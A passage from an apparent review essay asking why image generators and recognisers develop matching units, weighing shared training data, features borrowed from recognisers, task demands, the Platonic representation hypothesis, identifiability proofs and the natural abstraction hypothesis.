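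Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, combined the two approaches. Their model generates a recogniser's features and also aligns its own intermediate layers with them. Doing both improved the pictures for every encoder they tried, although it seems redundant. Across 27 encoders, spatial structure predicted quality when the recogniser was only an alignment target, with a correlation of 0.89. When the model only generated the recogniser's features, classification accuracy was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.13 for spatial structure. Generators can thus benefit from both kinds of information, depending on how they receive it. The combined model needed 35 passes through ImageNet to reach an FID of 2, compared with 177 for the original version.

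As with the perceptual loss used to train pMF, any match between the units of such a generator and DINOv2's could come from the training rather than from two networks independently reaching the same solution.

### Using generators for recognition

Researchers have also used features from diffusion models to classify pictures, segment them with few labels, and find corresponding points in two pictures, such as the left ears of two cats. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) list many such studies in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They also trained a whole generator to perform recognition tasks.

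Vision Banana, the system from Gabeur and colleagues, is a version of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro that gives its answers as images. When asked to mark skateboards in yellow, it produces a picture with yellow regions, and a simple program extracts those regions by colour. For depth, each colour represents a distance in metres. Gabeur and colleagues mixed a small amount of such data into the generator's original training data, and left out the training data of the benchmarks they tested on.

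Vision Banana labelled street scenes in the Cityscapes benchmark more accurately than SAM 3, a leading segmentation model, with an average IoU of 69.9% against 65.2%. A specialised model trained on Cityscapes reaches 84.2%. On depth estimation, Vision Banana's average over four datasets was slightly better than that of Depth Anything 3, a specialist model. It also kept its ability to generate images, since people preferred its images to the original generator's in 53.5% of comparisons.

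Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already had the representations needed for understanding images. But Google has not published the generator's training data, so outsiders cannot check how much recognition it had already learned. Other models also labelled the pictures used to teach it segmentation, so some of that skill may come from recognition models.

In November 2026, two groups tested the approach on generators with public weights, and both called their system *Open Vision Banana*. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, used FLUX.2-Klein, and Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, used Qwen-Image-2.1. The table gives results for street scenes and for finding an object from a description:

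| System | Cityscapes, average IoU | RefCOCOg, overall IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Banana | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Jadon and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 65.6% in one pass, 73.9% with 20 passes | 57.4% |
| Lin and colleagues, balanced version | 35.5% | 51.8% |

The first open system beats Vision Banana on Cityscapes only when it draws each answer 20 times with different colour codes and takes a majority vote. The gain came mostly from correcting regions that the model outlined well but painted in another category's colour. A generator can therefore detect more than a single drawing shows.

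Jadon and colleagues also tested a smaller FLUX.2-Klein before and after training, on segmentation queries that require some reasoning. Its score rose from 24.1% to 67.9%, with a language model rewriting the queries in both cases. The training updated every weight in its transformer and drew on a pool of 2.1 million examples. These scores don't establish whether the model already had the information needed for the task. It may have scored low at first only because it had not learned the output format, and the training could have added the information behind the higher score.

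Lin and colleagues found that the best depth version of their generator captured the shape of a room but not its size in metres. On indoor photographs, only 49.7% of its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Multiplying each picture's estimates by a single correction factor raised this to 92.6%. They also found that as the training loss on held-out examples fell, accuracy on Cityscapes tended to fall too, so drawing the answers better on average did not mean better recognition.

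### Shape and texture

A generator that recognises objects may still rely on different evidence. Without any extra training, a text-to-image diffusion model can classify a picture by trying each candidate label *c*. The researcher adds noise *ε* to the picture, gives the network the noisy picture *x*ₜ with the label, and chooses the label for which it predicts the noise best:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb E_{t,\varepsilon}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\rVert^2$$

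*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports tests of generative classifiers on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, out of all those that follow either shape or texture. People average 96%, with individuals between 92% and 99%. The generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti scored 99%, 93% and 92%, whereas most discriminative models favour texture.

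Added noise hides fine texture before outlines, which could push a diffusion model towards relying on shape. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti does not generate by removing noise. All three generators also learned from image-text pairs, so a fair test of the training task would compare them with recognisers trained on the same pairs.

The difference in behaviour does not rule out shared units. Two networks could both have units for elephant skin and for the outline of a cat, but weight them differently in the final decision. Two networks could also make the same decisions using entirely different units.

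### Why useful features need not be shared units

Features are useful for another task only if they contain the right information in a form that is easy to extract. Pixels contain everything visible in a picture, but not in such a form. Zheng and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on the standard autoencoder's code names only about 8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2's features, even though the code holds enough to redraw a photograph well. Linear classifiers do much better on diffusion models' features, and generators learn faster from recognisers' features, so the two kinds of network must share a good deal of easily extracted information, including which patches belong together and, to some extent, what the objects are.

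The help that the generator gets from DINOv2 in REPA cannot depend on which coordinate stands for what. If a researcher applied the same random rotation to all of DINOv2's output vectors before using them for REPA, the last layer of the small network *h* could learn that rotation, and the generator could reach exactly the same alignment loss.

One could connect the two lines of research by training the same generator with and without REPA and counting how many of its units match DINOv2's in each case. More matches with REPA would mean that alignment affects single units as well as whole layers. If the pictures improved but the number of matches did not rise, the generator would have gained content from DINOv2 but not its units.

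## Why models with opposite objectives might agree

If generators and recognisers learn different tasks and still develop some matching units, their tasks may not be the reason. *Rosetta Neurons* attributes the match to the world that both kinds of network learn about. It argues that some visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world", so different models can learn them whatever their task or design. The argument has four premises:

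1. Generators and recognisers have different objectives.
2. They develop some of the same units anyway.
3. Their objectives do not explain this.
4. Nothing else that the networks have in common explains it, apart from the visual world.

*Rosetta Neurons* does not state the fourth premise, but its conclusion depends on it. The paper also describes the shared representations as "dictated by the data". This is a weaker claim, because photographs show only a selection of what is in the world. Few people photograph a church's drains, for example, though many photograph its doors.

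The second premise is well supported for a minority of units. The other three are more doubtful.

### Shared photographs

Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence if one could have copied the other. Suppose a network develops a unit for dogs' noses with probability 0.9 if the visual world favours such units, and 0.1 if it does not. Two independent networks would both develop one with probability 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so finding the unit in both is 81 times as likely in the first case. If there is a 50% chance that the second network inherits the first one's result, the probabilities are 0.855 and 0.055, and the ratio falls to about 16 to 1. If the second network always inherits the result, it adds no evidence, and the ratio is 9 to 1, the same as for the first network alone.

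Most of the matched networks saw similar photographs. In the 2023 study, only StyleGAN2 and CLIP learned from collections other than ImageNet. BigGAN also received each image's category as an input, so it and the ResNet-50 classifier learned from the same photographs and the same thousand labels. In the 2026 study, the smaller generators learned from ImageNet, and Dravid and colleagues spread the 50,000 pictures used for matching evenly over ImageNet's categories. The recognisers had much larger training sets, but the developers of DINOv2 built its collection partly by searching the web for pictures that resembled those in ImageNet.

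Language models give a rough idea of how much identical training data matters. Dravid and colleagues matched two copies of Pythia-160M trained on the same text from different random weights. Only 3,156 of the 36,864 units, or 8.6%, had a match. In the ablation experiment, 2,672 of Pythia's units had a match in GPT-2, which has a somewhat different design and was trained on different web text. If the two counts used comparable settings, changing the data and the design reduced the number of matches by only about 15%.

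The comparison suggests that two networks do not need the same training examples to develop matching units. But both training sets are largely English web text, and both models learn to predict text, so the comparison cannot show whether the matching units reflect the structure of the world or the habits of people who write online. More than 90% of the units in Pythia-160M had no match in a second copy trained with the same data, design and objective, which also counts against the idea that the data dictate the units.

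### Features borrowed from recognisers

Some generators learned partly from trained recognisers, which is a more direct threat to independence than shared photographs. StyleGAN-XL is the clearest case. Sauer and colleagues used trained recognition networks in three parts of its training:

- The discriminators never see pixels. They receive randomly mixed features from two networks trained to classify images, EfficientNet and the vision transformer DeiT. The generator therefore learns about photographs only through what these classifiers extract from them.
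- The vector that tells the generator which category to draw starts as the average of EfficientNet's features for that category.
- A second DeiT model classifies each generated picture at all but the lowest resolutions, and the generator's loss rises if the answer is wrong.

In short training runs, the first of these changes, together with a smaller random input, lowered FID from 53.57 to 22.98. Adding DeiT to the discriminator's inputs later lowered it from 19.51 to 12.43. A generator trained through classifiers might do well on FID because FID also uses a classifier, so Sauer and colleagues calculated a second version with an untrained network. StyleGAN-XL still did far better than BigGAN, with 7.06 compared with 75.24 for images of 256 by 256 pixels, so its advantage is not just an artefact of the score. This check does not address whether the generator's units came from the classifiers.

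*Rosetta Neurons* matched StyleGAN-XL with recognisers that were not used to train it. But recognisers share features, so a match between StyleGAN-XL and DINO could partly reflect features that DINO shares with DeiT and that the generator picked up from DeiT during training. This affects much of the 2023 evidence, since the concept lists for tench and briards and the numerical reconstruction test all used StyleGAN-XL.

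The generators in the 2026 study also have links to recognisers. pMF is linked through its perceptual loss, which is based on VGG and ConvNeXt-V2. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* describes applying this loss only to training images with limited noise, because the network's output is otherwise too blurry. This link is easy to remove because the paper's experiments include a small pMF without the perceptual loss. That model has the same design and size as the smallest generator that Dravid and colleagues matched.

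The larger generators, from the Sana and Flux.2 families, work on a compressed code that an autoencoder turns into pixels. Developers commonly train such autoencoders with a perceptual loss, so recognition features can influence the code before the generator's training begins.

The Sana generator is a SANA-Sprint model, a fast model trained to imitate a slower one. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) describes this training as a combination of two methods. In the first, the model learns to give consistent results from different points on the path from noise to image. In the second, a discriminator compares the model's output with real data. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) explains that SANA-Sprint uses a form of the second method called latent adversarial distillation, in which the discriminator relies on features from a trained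 diffusion network. These features come from another generator, so this step is less of a problem than StyleGAN-XL's discriminators.

Black Forest Labs (2025) retrained the code for Flux.2 from scratch to make it easier for a generator to learn. In its technical report on the autoencoder, the company argues that codes which capture the meaning of a picture make training much more efficient. According to *FLUX.2*, chrisg777's blog notes on that report, the company got such a code by aligning the autoencoder with recognisers like DINOv2, much as REPA does. Dravid and colleagues matched Flux.2 with Pixio and OpenCLIP but not with DINOv2, so the influence of this alignment on those matches is again indirect.

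| Generator | Training pictures | Category or text given | Recognisers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | LSUN cats or horses | no | none |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | category | none |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | category | EfficientNet and DeiT |
| pMF | ImageNet | category | VGG and ConvNeXt-V2 |
| SANA-Sprint | pictures with text | text | probably through the autoencoder |
| Flux.2 | pictures with text | text | models like DINOv2, through the autoencoder |

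The type of influence also changes along the scaling curves. The smaller generators use a perceptual loss on pixels, while the largest has a code aligned with a recogniser. If alignment produces more matches than a perceptual loss does, the number of matches would appear to grow faster with size than it really does.

### The matches that escape the objection

StyleGAN2 offers the best evidence for independent agreement. It was trained without labels on photographs from LSUN rather than ImageNet, and its discriminator was trained from scratch. The self-supervised models DINO and MAE had no labels either. *Rosetta Neurons* reports that matched units carried a pose from a photograph of a dog to a StyleGAN2 picture of a cat, and neither borrowed features nor shared labels can explain this result. Borrowed features also cannot explain BigGAN's matches with DINO and MAE, although all three networks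 were trained on ImageNet.

Even the StyleGAN2 matches are not completely independent. ImageNet contains many cats, and both ImageNet and LSUN began with keyword searches for images on the web. People sorted LSUN's photographs with the help of a neural network, so images that were hard for a recogniser to classify may have been less likely to be included.

A cleaner experiment would train generators without labels and self-supervised recognisers from scratch, with no pretrained network in any loss, discriminator or autoencoder. Researchers would train several copies of each on each of two collections of photographs gathered in different ways, then count the matching units between every generator and every recogniser. If pairs trained on different collections had almost as many matches as pairs trained on the same one, shared photographs would explain little of the agreement. Researchers would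 also count matches between recognisers, to learn how many to expect when the tasks are the same. The collections would have to overlap in subject, because a generator trained on churches cannot produce the pictures needed to find a recogniser's units for dogs.

Both collections would still consist of photographs of the same world, so this experiment could not show that the world's structure is the cause. Researchers could test this more directly by training both kinds of network on computer-rendered animals whose parts are arranged differently, for example with the nose placed independently of the eyes. If real faces produce matched units for whole faces but altered faces produce them only for separate parts, the regularities in the images determine what the networks share.

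### Other common causes

People usually hold the camera level, put the subject in the middle and photograph dogs from the front. A unit for dogs' noses may result as much from these habits as from the anatomy of dogs. Networks trained on scenes have different object units from those trained on ImageNet, which shows that the choice of pictures matters.

Mahner and colleagues tested how training data affects the dimensions that recur across recognisers. Six models trained on the standard version of ImageNet and six trained on a much larger version had about the same average universality. Seven CLIP models of the same design, trained on different collections of web images, also had similar scores. But a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for models of the same type trained on varied objects. Universality may therefore depend little on which large collection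 of web images is used, although a narrow collection gives a lower score. None of these comparisons includes pictures that nobody chose to take, such as footage from a camera attached to an animal.

Similar designs could be another shared cause. Nearly all of the matched networks apply an activation function to each unit separately, which makes single units different from other directions in activation space. All of them were also trained by gradient descent. Untrained networks have few matches, so design alone is not enough, but it could still affect which features single units come to represent during training.

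Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task and found no reliable difference in universality between convolutional networks, transformers and two other designs. They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. But equal averages do not rule out an effect of design. Suppose each of two designs has ten models, and dimensions agree at 0.5 between models of the same design and 0.1 between models of different designs. Every model then has the same average universality, about 0.29, even though most of the agreement depends on sharing a design. A better test would compare agreement within each design with agreement between designs.

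Some of the comparisons also include few models. Among ten self-supervised models, those that learn by comparing images scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than those trained on other tasks. The difference was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten models are too few to conclude that the objective makes no difference.

The third premise, that the objectives do not explain the agreement, is weak for a different reason: two tasks with different goals can still require the same intermediate step. A generator that draws a dog has to make the nostrils, muzzle and eyes fit together. It can do this by setting the position of the nose once and using it for everything nearby, which is simpler than coordinating every pair of pixels. A recogniser has to tell more than a hundred breeds of dog apart for ImageNet, and it can use the position of the nose to find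 the features that distinguish them. A unit that represents the nose is therefore useful for both tasks.

This explanation is compatible with one based on the structure of the world, because the nose is a useful intermediate step only because of how dogs look. But the visual world contains many regularities, and the task affects which of them a network represents. In the Taskonomy encoders, which share a design and training images, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. The early self-supervised networks that solved jigsaw puzzles also had few object units, even though their training photographs were full of objects. *Rosetta Neurons* therefore goes too far in suggesting that models can learn the shared concepts regardless of the task.

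### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader version of the argument. It proposes that, as neural networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same reality, and a good enough learner could infer that reality from either.

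Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by checking whether they had the same nearest neighbours for each picture. Models that could solve more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models on matching pictures and captions, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and 1 was noise or a real difference. All 78 vision models were recognisers, so comparing them does not show whether models with opposite objectives agree.

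They suggest three reasons for convergence. A network that has to solve many tasks has fewer possible solutions, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical example. Suppose that a network learns by telling pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. With enough capacity and data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* becomes

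$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

If grass appears in 10% of scenes, sheep in 2% and both in 1.5%, they occur together 7.5 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. This number depends on how often the things occur together, not on how a sensor records them. If pictures and captions both recorded every event without losing any information, a network trained on the pictures and another trained on the captions would learn the same table of similarities.

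Real pictures and captions lose information. A photograph does not record a smell, and a caption rarely gives the exact position of every leaf. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) varied how much information two kinds of data shared. They found that the networks' agreement depended on this overlap, and that more agreement did not always go with better performance.

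Other critics question the measurements. Gröger and colleagues showed that network size can inflate similarity scores, and that after correction mainly the agreement on close neighbours remained. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's universality and its number of parameters (0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). This fits poorly with the prediction that larger and better models converge, although the universality score covers 50 broad dimensions and could miss finer agreement.

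The criticism most relevant to shared units comes from Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied very small generators that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced almost identical images but had very different units. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

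A network's units therefore depend on more than the pictures it draws, and can depend heavily on how it reaches its solution. The experiment is an extreme case, because each network draws only one picture and does not need to represent a mouth that can move. A generator trained on millions of faces has to draw mouths in many positions. But nearly all matching studies compare networks trained by gradient descent, so part of the agreement may come from the training method.

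Even if the Platonic hypothesis is correct, it does not predict shared units, because it concerns only the similarities between pictures.

### Proofs that training recovers hidden factors

Other theoretical work gives conditions under which training must recover the factors that produced the data. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that every image comes from a list of hidden factors **z**, such as the position and colour of an object, through an unknown function *g*. A self-supervised encoder *f* learns to give similar outputs for pairs of images with similar factors, and different outputs for random pairs. They prove that the best possible encoder satisfies

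$$f(g(\mathbf z)) = R\,\mathbf z,$$

where *R* is a fixed rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder thus undoes *g* without any labels and without knowing what the factors are.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It treats each combination of factors as a point on a sphere and requires all combinations to be equally common. The factors of paired images must differ in a particular random way, and the encoder needs the right number of outputs and unlimited data. Different combinations of factors must also always produce different images. Ordinary photographs violate this last condition, since a photograph of a sofa can look the same whether or not a dog is hidden behind it.

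Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) extend the result to classifiers in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that the images in each category cluster around a typical combination of factors, and that there are enough categories to cover every direction in which the factors can vary. Under these conditions, a classifier also recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. This helps explain how a network trained only to name scenes can represent trees. If a forest, a park and a street differ in how many trees they contain, separating many such categories requires information about trees.

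A common set of factors would give a precise meaning to the claim that networks discover the structure of the world. But the rotation *R* can differ between networks, so these results do not explain why networks share units.

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version in which only the order, sign and scale of the factors remain unknown. Each output then corresponds to one factor, so two networks would have matching units. This version requires paired images to differ factor by factor, as they would if most changes affected a few factors strongly instead of all of them slightly. For example, a dog might move while the light and the background stay the same. Whether natural images come close enough to this condition is an open question.

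The proofs describe an encoder's final representation, whereas many of the matched units are in earlier layers. They also do not cover generators. A GAN's training objective leaves even more freedom. If the generator's random input numbers come from a normal distribution, rotating them does not change their distribution. A generator that first rotates its input would therefore produce the same range of pictures, and the discriminator could not distinguish it from the original. Activation functions limit this freedom in later layers, but no comparable theorem shows that those layers must have units for trees or noses.

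### Contours in the brain and in diffusion models

A comparison with the brain gives a more specific example of how image statistics could lead to agreement. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, studied how networks join short line segments into longer contours. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, long-range connections link neurons that respond to similar orientations at different positions. Earlier studies of natural scenes found that nearby edges tend to lie along a common line or curve, so these connections fit a regularity that researchers can measure without any neural network.

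Yun and colleagues built a small model in which each unit *z*ᵢ stands for a simple pattern, such as a short edge. To remove noise from an image *x*, the model searches for the activations that minimise

$$E = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-\Phi z\rVert^2 + \gamma(\sigma)\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i |z_i| + \tfrac12 z^{\mathsf T} M z\Big).$$

The first term measures how badly the patterns in *Φ* reproduce the image at noise level *σ*. The second keeps most units inactive, as in sparse coding. The matrix *M* describes how pairs of units affect each other, and *γ* sets the weight of these expectations. Ordinary sparse coding leaves out *M* and treats the patterns as independent.

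After training on natural scenes, *M* had excitatory connections between edges that lie along the same line, much like those in the visual cortex. The model completed broken contours and removed noise much better than a version without *M*. It performed almost as well as an ordinary diffusion network with the same number of parameters.

To compare the two, Yun and colleagues calculated which small changes to a noisy image most affected the cleaned-up result. In both networks, these changes followed the contours and bridged their gaps. When they trained the networks on faces, the changes affected several features together, for example by moving both eyes. They conclude that the brain, diffusion models and sparse coding all capture "the same intrinsic statistics of natural images".

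The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for contours. Yun and colleagues trained their model and the diffusion network to remove noise from the same kinds of pictures, so the two share both an objective and data. The brain is the only independent case, and the comparison with it mostly concerns the pattern of connections. Yun and colleagues also compared the two artificial networks' overall responses without matching their units.

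A search for nameable units could overlook some that matter. In the model trained on faces, more than 30% of the units had almost no visible pattern of their own, and a picture reconstructed from these units alone showed nothing. But when Yun and colleagues disabled them, the model became much worse at cleaning up very noisy faces, and changes to different parts of a face no longer fitted together. These units influenced the picture only through their connections to other units, so labels based on their own visible patterns would miss their function.

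### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general reason for different learners to find the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), starts from the observation that most details of a system have no effect far away from it. To predict how a container of gas will push on a piston, one needs its temperature, volume and amount, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

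- For most systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters at a distance.
- These summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- A wide range of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

The hypothesis matters for AI safety because people need to specify goals and check what a system is doing. If an AI system represents the world in concepts close to human ones, researchers could look inside it for the concept they care about. That concept may not be there if the system's concepts are alien.

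A tree fits the first claim fairly well. If you know where a tree is, you can predict its shadow, the texture of its bark and what will be there tomorrow, while the exact angle of each leaf helps you predict little else. Finding tree units in both a generator and a classifier therefore supports the third claim, subject to the doubts about independence. Mahner and colleagues found that people could usually name the most universal dimensions, which gives the second claim some support. When other researchers trained nine models further to agree with human judgements of similarity, eight of them became more universal.

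The hypothesis allows these summaries to be spread across several units, so it is compatible with the small and shrinking share of matched units in large networks. The unmatched units would fit the hypothesis if they store shared concepts in a different arrangement, but not if they store features that no other network has.

Trees and noses are also easy cases. They have a characteristic appearance and a definite place in a picture, and the matching method relies on both because it compares activation maps position by position. Concepts such as ownership, consent or deception have no fixed appearance. Two photographs of a person picking up a bicycle can look the same even if only one shows a theft. A shared unit for noses is therefore weak evidence that networks will share one for theft. Pythia has a unit for JavaScript, which is more abstract than a nose but also has distinctive surface patterns.

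Agreement on typical examples can also hide disagreement about the limits of a concept. Suppose that two on/off units are each on at 1% of positions and have a correlation of 0.9. About one in ten of the positions that activate one unit then do not activate the other. These could be random errors, or they could all be one kind of borderline case, such as wolves or statues of dogs. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit for cats and dogs represents one concept if the category is mammals but two if the category is species. A correlation does not show which category a unit follows on pictures outside the sample. For a concept such as harm, unusual cases may matter most.

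The matches are useful for interpretability research even if their cause is uncertain. Dravid and colleagues suggest using them to find units that are likely to have a clear meaning, without first choosing a list of concepts. A researcher who has worked out what a unit does in one network could also test the same explanation on the units it matches in other networks, which should take less work than starting again.

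Networks that learned from similar photographs, or from one another, can have the same faults. StyleGAN-XL, for example, was trained using classifiers, so its agreement with DINO about a dog's hidden tongue is harder to treat as two independent observations. A safety check that examines only matched units would miss most of a large network, including any feature that only one model has learned.
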